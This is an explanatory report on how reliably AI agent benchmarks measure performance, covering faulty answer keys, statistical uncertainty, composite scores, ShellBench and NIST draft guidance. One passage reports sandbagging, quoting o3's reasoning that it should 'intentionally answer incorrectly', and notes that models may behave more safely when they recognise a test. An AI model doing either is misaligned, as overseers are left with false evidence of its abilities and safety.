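Bean and colleagues also found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the share may have risen since. Some newer studies do much better. For example, *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, uses paired differences and clustered standard errors as Miller recommends, and runs each system three times.

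Other recent evidence suggests such care is still unusual. Bjarnason and colleagues describe running agents once per task as standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none came with a margin set in advance or with the individual results needed to check the claim. Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined twelve papers in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), and only two fully disclosed how the models were run, including how multiple attempts were combined into a score. That audit is small and relied on one person's judgment.

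Error bars on AI companies' charts very often show one standard error either side of the score, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Readers may mistake this range for a 95% confidence interval, but it is only about half as wide and contains the true value about 68% of the time.

Luck also affects training, because training a model again from a different random start could produce a somewhat better or worse one. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Four gave results for more than one training run or a spread between runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a customer who uses the finished model doesn't need results from other runs. But when a developer credits a one-point gain to a new training method, repeated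 tests of a single trained model can't show whether the method or a lucky training run produced it.

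## Errors in the tests themselves

A confidence interval does not account for mistakes in the test. If the answer key to a task is wrong, running the agent more times only gives a more precise estimate of how often it matches the wrong answer.

The airline tasks in τ-bench are the best-studied example. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared every task with the airline's written policy and corrected the answer keys for 24 of the 50. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

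In 31 of the 50 tasks, the simulated customer's instructions also lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, only one of which the test accepts. Cuadron and colleagues clarified the instructions as well as correcting the keys, then tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
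| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original gaps between the models' scores were small enough to be due to chance, but the faults had also hidden a 20-point difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3.

The count of 24 is not exact. One of the corrections only allows the agent to make the same three changes to a booking in a different order, which probably never affected a score, because τ-bench compares the final state of the database. The audit also missed some faults. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of the earlier work. They found 25 faulty tasks, 20 of which were on the earlier list.

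The other five are among the 26 "clean" tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used in their reliability study. One requires the agent to issue a certificate that the policy forbids. Cuadron and colleagues had found the same fault in a neighbouring task. GPT-5.5 failed at least once on seven or eight of the 26 tasks, so errors in the test may have caused several of those failures.

### Which reliability scores a wrong key changes

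Rabanser and colleagues compared their results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 that were not faulty. Without the 24 faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

A wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks correctly and reports 95% confidence in each, but the answer keys to 20 of the tasks are wrong. Its recorded success rate is 80%, so it looks overconfident when it was slightly too cautious. Its calibration error is recorded as 0.15 instead of 0.05, and its Brier score as 0.18 instead of 0.0025. Its confidence also appears to separate successes from failures no better than chance, because it was equally confident in the 20 tasks wrongly marked as failures.

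Removing faulty tasks can either raise or lower an agent's consistency score. An agent that always follows the policy will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, and the formula for outcome consistency counts this as perfectly consistent. Removing that task can therefore lower the score. Removing a task with ambiguous instructions can raise it, because the agent may interpret the instructions differently from run to run. The 24 tasks included faults of both kinds, which probably explains why removing them had no regular effect on consistency.

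A task that an agent always fails has no effect on its robustness score. If the agent falls from 60 successes to 54 on 100 sound tasks, its score is 54/60, or 0.9. Adding 50 impossible tasks lowers the success rates to 40% and 36%, but their ratio is still 0.9.

Errors in the tests affect pass^k most. Across 13 agents, Kirgis and colleagues found an average pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% after they removed the 25 they judged faulty, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The doubling is weak evidence that those tasks were faulty, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. Their manual check of each task is better evidence.

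### Are models reliable on easy questions?

When models reach 90% to 95% on a benchmark, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using 3,662 questions from 15 older benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures.

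The researchers gave each question to several leading models and then inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected the tests' wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One word problem, for instance, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls".

They removed 662 questions, or 18%. More than half of these came from one benchmark of questions about pictures. Of the 3,062 text questions, they removed 310 and corrected the answers to 26, so about 11% were faulty. Two of the three logic benchmarks, whose questions a program had generated, had no faults.

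The effect on models' scores varied widely:

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed or corrected | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions caused most of the recorded errors on eight of the 14 text benchmarks. But about half of the errors on GSM8K were real mistakes by the models, as were nearly all of those on Winograd WSC. In one WSC question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

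OpenAI's o1, on its high reasoning setting, had the best overall score but still made 13 errors on the 2,752 remaining text questions, about one in 200. Cleaning the data also made patterns in the errors easier to see. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning method misses a wrong answer key when every model agrees with it, because nobody then inspects the question. The models keep credit for the wrong answer. The corrections seem careful, though. On 100 mathematics questions that other experts had also reviewed, the two sets of answers differed on only one, where the other reviewers had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

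### A few bad questions near 100%

Suppose 2% of the questions in a benchmark have wrong keys, so that every correct answer to them counts as a failure. The effect depends on how good the agent is:

| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 51% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |

The faulty questions hardly matter when an agent fails half the time. But if an engineer cuts an agent's true failure rate by 90%, from 1% to 0.1%, the recorded rate falls by less than a third. To show that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, testers need a benchmark with far fewer than one bad question in 1,000.

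Existing benchmarks fall far short of this standard. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers had to correct 48 of 100 randomly chosen examples from BIRD, a test of writing database queries. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, and experts had revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them.

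In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged 25.7% of them as having a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment. Excluding the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by 9.9% and changed the models' ranking.

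The 25.7% is a rough estimate because models make mistakes when auditing tests. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 of the audit's findings by hand and fully confirmed only eight. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks, of which people confirmed 23, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which people confirmed 24. Automated audits also miss faults. Wang and colleagues' method found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had listed to fix. Automated audits are a good way to choose tasks for people to check, but they are too unreliable to justify deleting tasks without that check.

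### Passes the agent didn't earn

Some faults make an agent look better than it is. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of them and scores 38%, higher than the 35% achieved by an agent based on GPT-4o.

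This useless agent would also score very well on most measures of reliability. It gets the same result on every run, so its outcome consistency is 1 and its pass^k is 38% however large k is. Its results don't change when testers reword the request or break the tools. It never makes an unauthorised change or refunds the wrong amount. Testers can't identify such an agent from reliability scores that are independent of capability, so they need to report the success rate beside those scores and make sure it is sound.

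A model may also have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K as a likely case, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. Contamination can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy. A model that remembers an answer can give it correctly and confidently on every run, so it looks more consistent and better calibrated than it would on new questions. Keeping some questions secret helps, but Bean and colleagues warn that developers can overfit to a popular benchmark even in good faith, by repeatedly choosing the methods that improve its score.

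An unexpectedly high score can be a warning sign. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors limited scores on the airline tasks to about 70%, and in 2025 they found the same problems in the successor, τ²-bench. Claude Fable 5's score of 79.9% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, published by OpenRouter in October 2026, is above that limit. The score alone doesn't show whether someone has since corrected the tasks, the estimate was too low, or the model learned to match the answer key's mistakes.

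Agents with web access can find answers online without having seen them in training, as Princeton's agents did on GAIA. Kirgis and colleagues describe another case, on a set of cybersecurity puzzles called Cybench, where agents found online write-ups that contained the exact answers. Finding a published solution is a useful skill, but real security problems often have none, so an agent that depends on write-ups may succeed every time in the test and then fail in actual use.

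Nobody can detect such errors from a list of passes and failures, so Kirgis and colleagues want testers to examine the full logs of what agents do. They argue that this would be necessary even with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable and tasks longer. τ-bench supports their argument, since it rewarded an agent for doing nothing, which its makers presumably didn't intend.

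### Failures that aren't the agent's fault

An agent can fail because of its scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In another evaluation, the benchmark's instructions called for the agent to decline some questions, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged it to return as much information as possible. An agent given these conflicting instructions could look unable to recognise its own limits.

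A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In an evaluation by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a good result on physics questions would count against it, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly.

These individual cases don't show how often models sandbag, but they do show two ways sandbagging could mislead testers. A model that deliberately underperforms on only some runs will look erratic, even though the variation comes from its guesses about the test. And if a model considers cheating but then answers honestly, its result looks the same as that of a model that never considered it, although a tester would want to know the difference.

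Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, which is at least as serious a problem for safety scores. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test will break fewer rules during the test than in actual use. Repeating the test won't reveal this if the model recognises it each time.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that good results on it wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. The score would be valid for that kind of exam question but not for mathematics in general.

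Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to see how well benchmarks deal with this problem. They selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts reviewed them. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations.

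These percentages partly depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review excluded benchmarks that companies had released without publishing at these conferences. It also ends in 2024, before many of the agent benchmarks now in use were released.

τ-bench's construct validity is limited too, even on the tasks with sound keys. Its score is meant to show whether an agent can reliably serve customers. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy, and had a language model judge whether the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into a violation. An airline with many persistent customers would get very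 different results from the two models, and pass^5 wouldn't warn it.

### A checklist for people who build agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of benchmark faults. It has three parts. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the scorer passes an agent only if it has succeeded. The third part covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty, comparisons with baselines and known weaknesses.

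Most of the items are practical. Builders should clear away data left over from earlier tasks, keep agents away from the answers and freeze the test environment so it doesn't change after release. They should try to supply a program that solves each task automatically, to prove the task is possible. If a language model does the grading, they should measure its accuracy first.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. For eight of the ten, the developers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

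Errors in the tests made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated how often the code was correct by 31 percentage points because it tried too few kinds of input. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, used live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section. This lowered one leading agent's score on the section by 28 points. An agent tested before and after the changes would have appeared to become less reliable, even though only the websites had changed.

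An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench, and Zhu and colleagues report this figure as the amount by which the benchmark overestimates performance. A working agent's score is inflated by less, because an agent that checks the policy and correctly refuses an impossible request deserves to pass. Calculating the inflation for a working agent requires reading its logs.

The checklist was most directly useful on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development. Zhu and colleagues found that its scorer counted some failed attacks as successes and that a flaw in the setup gave agents a shortcut. Fixing these faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

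Other items on the checklist are harder to satisfy. One is to verify that a benchmark's answers are correct, but the two audits of τ-bench's airline tasks, both by people who knew the benchmark well, disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

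## One score or a profile of several

Once testers have sound tasks and enough runs, they have to decide whether to publish one combined score or a reliability profile, which is a set of separate scores.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable scored 17 percentage points higher than Astra on Epoch's own tasks, where Astra averaged 65%.

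The gap depends on how Epoch scores the work. Each percentage is the average share of a grading checklist that a model's work satisfied. If Epoch counted finished tasks instead, the two models would be level again, both at zero, because none of the six models tested met the full standard on any task. A high average can also hide a serious fault. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

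The 17-point gap is also uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and if November's set was about as small, two or three tasks could account for the whole difference. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the averages.

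### Who needs which score

A model with a higher overall score can still be weaker at a particular kind of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. A software company that chose by the overall score would pick the weaker model for its purposes.

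Users also differ in which failures they can tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that work alone. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant merely annoys the programmer who reviews it, but nobody reviews a customer-service agent's similar mistake before it reaches the customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Users of the two kinds of agent would weight consistency very differently, and they can do so only if testers report it separately.

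Harm most clearly needs a separate score, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score.

### The case for one number

A buyer has to choose one agent, so somebody has to weigh the twelve separate scores against each other. A specialist may do this better than a busy manager.

A stronger model tends to do better at most things, which also limits how much information a single score loses. If one factor explained all the variation between models, a single score would lose nothing. Epoch's index places every model on one scale, so it relies on one factor explaining much of the variation.

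The reliability scores of the agents in Princeton's current table only partly fit this picture. The correlation between two scores is 1 when they rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.42 between consistency and predictability, 0.29 between predictability and robustness, and 0.18 between consistency and robustness. A single score could therefore capture at most about 53% of the variation in the three. These figures are rough because the table has only 15 agents.

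Reporting separate scores also makes it more likely that a tester will find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two agents are equally good and a tester compares them on twelve independent measures, each with a 5% risk of showing a false difference. The chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Combining the measures into one score averages out some of this noise.

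Developers can also pick whichever score makes their product look best. In Princeton's table, nine of the 15 agents rank first or tie for first on at least one of the twelve measures, including the least accurate agent, which succeeds in 16.7% of its runs but has a perfect score for coping with faults. Cherry-picking is harder when developers can advertise only one number, calculated by somebody else.

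### How weights change the order

Rabanser and colleagues give consistency, predictability and robustness equal weight in their overall score. They call this a default and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their own application. The agents in tenth and eleventh place in Princeton's table show how much can depend on it:

| | Tenth | Eleventh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 27.6% | 46.7% |
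| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Overall, consistency counted twice | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Overall, predictability counted twice | 0.72 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, the two agents tie. With the same results, counting consistency twice puts the tenth agent ahead, and counting predictability twice puts the eleventh clearly ahead. The tied score also doesn't show that one agent succeeds far more often than the other.

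Equal weights don't give the three dimensions equal influence either. Across the 15 agents, predictability scores range from 0.43 to 0.84, robustness from 0.84 to 0.99, and consistency from 0.69 to 0.84. Predictability varies about three times as much as either of the others, so it largely determines the ranking. Rescaling the dimensions to the same spread would fix this, but then every agent's score would depend on which other agents were in the table.

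Some weights are hidden in the choice of tasks. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks, covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose the fields where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact, and left out others such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx even though Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering. The models rank differently on Epoch's test of its own work, and each ranking may be right for the work it covers.

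A review of the Princeton preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, criticises its lack of guidance on weights. In financial services, broken rules matter far more than uneven costs, whereas the reverse may be true for a research assistant. The review suggests a simple guide for choosing weights based on whether an agent's actions can be undone, whether a person oversees it and how much is at stake. It also raises the possibility that the measures overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. The modest correlations between the three dimensions suggest that this isn't a serious problem for the overall average.

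Minimum scores are an alternative to weights. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require a minimum for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into regular use. A buyer could then rank the remaining agents by price or success rate, without having to decide how much extra speed makes up for a wrongful refund. But an agent just below a minimum is excluded, even if the difference is due to chance.

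### HELM and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Testers were already scoring models on several dimensions before agents became common. In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). They tested 30 language models and, where possible, scored each for accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. More accurate models were usually more robust, but they were better calibrated on some tests and worse on others. Rabanser and colleagues name HELM as an inspiration. But the models in HELM only produced text, so Liang's team didn't need to measure whether a system took the same steps twice or deleted something it shouldn't have.

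Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the cost of running each agent beside its accuracy. An agent can often become more accurate by making more attempts or reasoning for longer, so ranking agents by accuracy alone rewards higher spending. But in the project's 2025 results, raising a model's reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in most comparisons, so users who chose the higher setting often paid more without getting better accuracy. The project added its pages on reliability later.

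### ShellBench

ShellBench reports success, repeatability, safety and cost for the same set of tasks. It comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, the data company Parsewave and several other organisations. A preprint in November 2026 covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The later version, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), reports 84,600 attempts by 19 models.

Koc and colleagues sorted over 10 million real requests to AI assistants into groups of similar requests and used the largest groups as starting points for the benchmark's 100 everyday tasks. An LLM judge grades 90 of the tasks. Each of these starts with a folder of realistic files, typically 188, some out of date or contradictory. The 90 tasks have 721 pass-or-fail criteria in total, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Models made three attempts at each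 task, at three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five scaffolds.

These are the results for the six models with the highest pass rates:

| Model | Pass rate | All three attempts pass | Attempts that fail a safety criterion | Estimated cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
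| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 9.5% | $0.56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.7% | 39.1% | 10.8% | $0.18 |

Across all 19 models, the pass rate is a good guide to most of the other measures. It has a correlation of 0.97 with the share of tasks passed three times out of three, and −0.78 with the share of attempts that fail a safety criterion. The safety correlation is partly automatic, since an attempt that fails a safety criterion can't pass. These results are good evidence for the view that a buyer can learn most of what matters from one score.

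But few buyers are choosing between the best model and the worst. The leading models have similar pass rates but differ more in cost and safety. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate is within 1.1 points of GPT-6 Astra's, at about a sixth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon differ by only 0.1 points in pass rate, but about half of Gemini's failed attempts involve a safety criterion, compared with less than a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Some of Gemini's safety failures may reflect missing work. In two of the scaffolds, more than 13% of its attempts failed every criterion, which suggests that it often delivered nothing. Excluding those attempts lowers its safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%, still well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 9.4%.

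Minimum scores work well on a table like this. A buyer who accepts safety failures in at most 10% of attempts can choose from three models, the cheapest of which is GPT-6.1 Sol. If the buyer also wants all three attempts to pass on at least 46% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol misses the minimum by 0.2 points, and the buyer would choose GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs nearly three times as much. A 0.2-point difference on a benchmark of 100 tasks is too small to justify that decision, so the buyer should treat the minimum as approximate.

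The models' order also depends on settings that the averages combine. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra moves from fourth place to first, with 66.4%. More effort helped 18 of the 19 models, unlike in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 results. Changing the scaffold can also reverse the order. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 63.0% to 55.4% in Claude Code, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 64.7% to 60.0% in Codex. For the five models with the highest pass rates, scores typically varied by 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 points between models, so a buyer choosing among them should consider the scaffold as carefully as the model.

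Requiring an agent to pass every criterion is itself a choice of weights, and a severe one. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits everyone and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%) but passed in only 220 (26%). In 518 attempts, the only fault was a failure to name the right files. A user who only needed a restaurant would put the success rate at 98%, though one who had to justify the expense might agree with the stricter figure.

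"Safety" also has a broad meaning here. The criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to include picking up a child from school, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues don't measure severity, so this omission counts the same as leaking a password.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is one of the models in the table. Human graders agreed with 89.9% of a sample of its decisions. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. Since passes are much more common than failures, even a small share of wrong passes could offset the wrong failures, so the true failure rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. The check pooled all the models, so it can't show whether the judge graded its own work more leniently.

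Small errors add up when an attempt has to pass every criterion. People confirmed 94% of the judge's passes overall. If the judge's errors were independent and it passed an attempt on seven criteria, a person would confirm all seven passes about 65% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on ambiguous criteria, but nobody compared the judge's verdicts with people's on whole tasks.

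### Has reliability risen with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench's airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to fail. They acknowledge that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the method of testing may also contribute.

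In the current table, average success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing these ranges directly exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the scales differ. The least accurate agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, so that third of the overall score has almost no room to rise. Reliability still lags when each range is compared with the room for improvement. The highest reliability score is 58% of the way from the lowest score to a perfect 1, while the highest success rate is 76% of the way from the lowest rate to 100%.

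The scores also depend on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues intended. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success, p, on every task and always claims to be 100% sure. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², rises from 0.04 to 0.64. Its predictability score equals its success rate, so it also rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If its robustness is perfect and its scores for trajectory and resource consistency stay at 0.75, its overall reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.87. That is almost the full range of Princeton's table, even though the agent has become no better at repeating its steps or recognising its mistakes.

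The link is also strong for real agents, though they aren't so simple. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between average success rate and overall reliability is 0.92, and an agent's success rate alone typically predicts its overall reliability score to within about 0.02. About three quarters of the rise in overall reliability that goes with a higher success rate comes from the predictability score, whose correlation with success rate is 0.93. The correlation is 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

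Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to separate reliability from capability, and that theirs may not suit every setting. The overlap between the two weakens the claim that the overall score measures something separate, but it supports their main finding, because if part of the small improvement is just higher accuracy, everything else improved even less. Discrimination, for example, doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. The most accurate agent in the table, with an 80.0% success rate, scores 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than random ratings, and an agent that succeeds in 27.9% of runs has the same score.

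ShellBench includes newer models, and whether they look more reliable depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on 26% of tasks. The average share of tasks with mixed results, across all combinations of model and scaffold, was 33%. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, had mixed results on 15% to 31% of tasks, a range inferred from its pass rate and the share of tasks it passed all three times. By this measure, Astra, the strongest model, may be no more consistent than Luna.

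A user who cares about tasks that the model can do would see more progress. Of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed at least once, it passed 65% every time, compared with an average of 44%. Weak models have few mixed results mainly because they fail so many tasks every time, which doesn't make them useful. The 65% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent with work it has done before, and it suggests that reliability rises with capability. It also means that the leading model failed at least once on about a third of the tasks it could do.

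### Whether capable agents will be reliable anyway

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability is worth testing separately even if it rises with capability. Separate tests might be unnecessary for an agent that always succeeds, since it is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

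Their own results only partly support this reply. Three agents in Princeton's table have success rates between 79.0% and 80.0% and overall reliability scores of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, so the overall score adds very little to what their accuracy already shows. Their separate scores differ more, with consistency ranging from 0.77 to 0.84 and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.66. Two less accurate agents, with success rates of 50.3% and 52.8%, differ more in overall score, at 0.80 and 0.73. The less accurate one keeps 96% of its successes when testers reword the instructions, while the other keeps 76%. The reply is therefore a better argument for publishing a profile than for publishing the overall score.

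The objection applies to consistency well before an agent is perfect. An agent with a 99% success rate can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96. But this holds only for the tasks in the test. People will give a more capable agent harder work, and its success rate on that work may be far below 99%.

The argument fails for safety, even when an agent always succeeds. An airline agent that made every booking change correctly but always skipped the identity check would score 100% for accuracy and 0 for compliance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore concede too much if they mean the argument to cover all four dimensions.

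## How standards bodies write evaluation guidance

A buyer can compare two companies' test results only if both companies tested in much the same way. Standards bodies encourage this by publishing instructions for testing. Some are advice that one government institute writes, and others are consensus standards that many countries negotiate and vote on. Both are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding.

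On 30 January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, released draft guidance called NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government, wrote the draft. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices draw on CAISI's work with leading US AI organisations on evaluating their models, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. The draft is for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside testing organisations.

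CAISI calls the practices preliminary. It gave the public 60 days to comment, until 31 March, and asked which practices were established and which were emerging.

### Nine practices in three parts

| Part | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Objectives and benchmarks | Define the objective; select benchmarks that meet it |
| Running the evaluation | Design the protocol; write the code; run the evaluation and track results; debug |
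| Analysis and reporting | Analyse the results statistically; share details and data; make qualified claims |

CAISI wants evaluators to begin by writing down what they are measuring and how they will use the result. It also wants them to record whether a benchmark measures this directly or only measures something related. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks that stay the same over time and have answers that software can verify, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

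The protocol is a test's full set of procedures, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring. CAISI treats the number of runs per question as a protocol setting for the evaluator to choose, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). More runs reduce uncertainty but cost more. For the analysis, CAISI recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, and it distinguishes variation between runs from variation due to the choice of questions. NIST's later report on statistical models, AI 800-3, builds on the same distinction.

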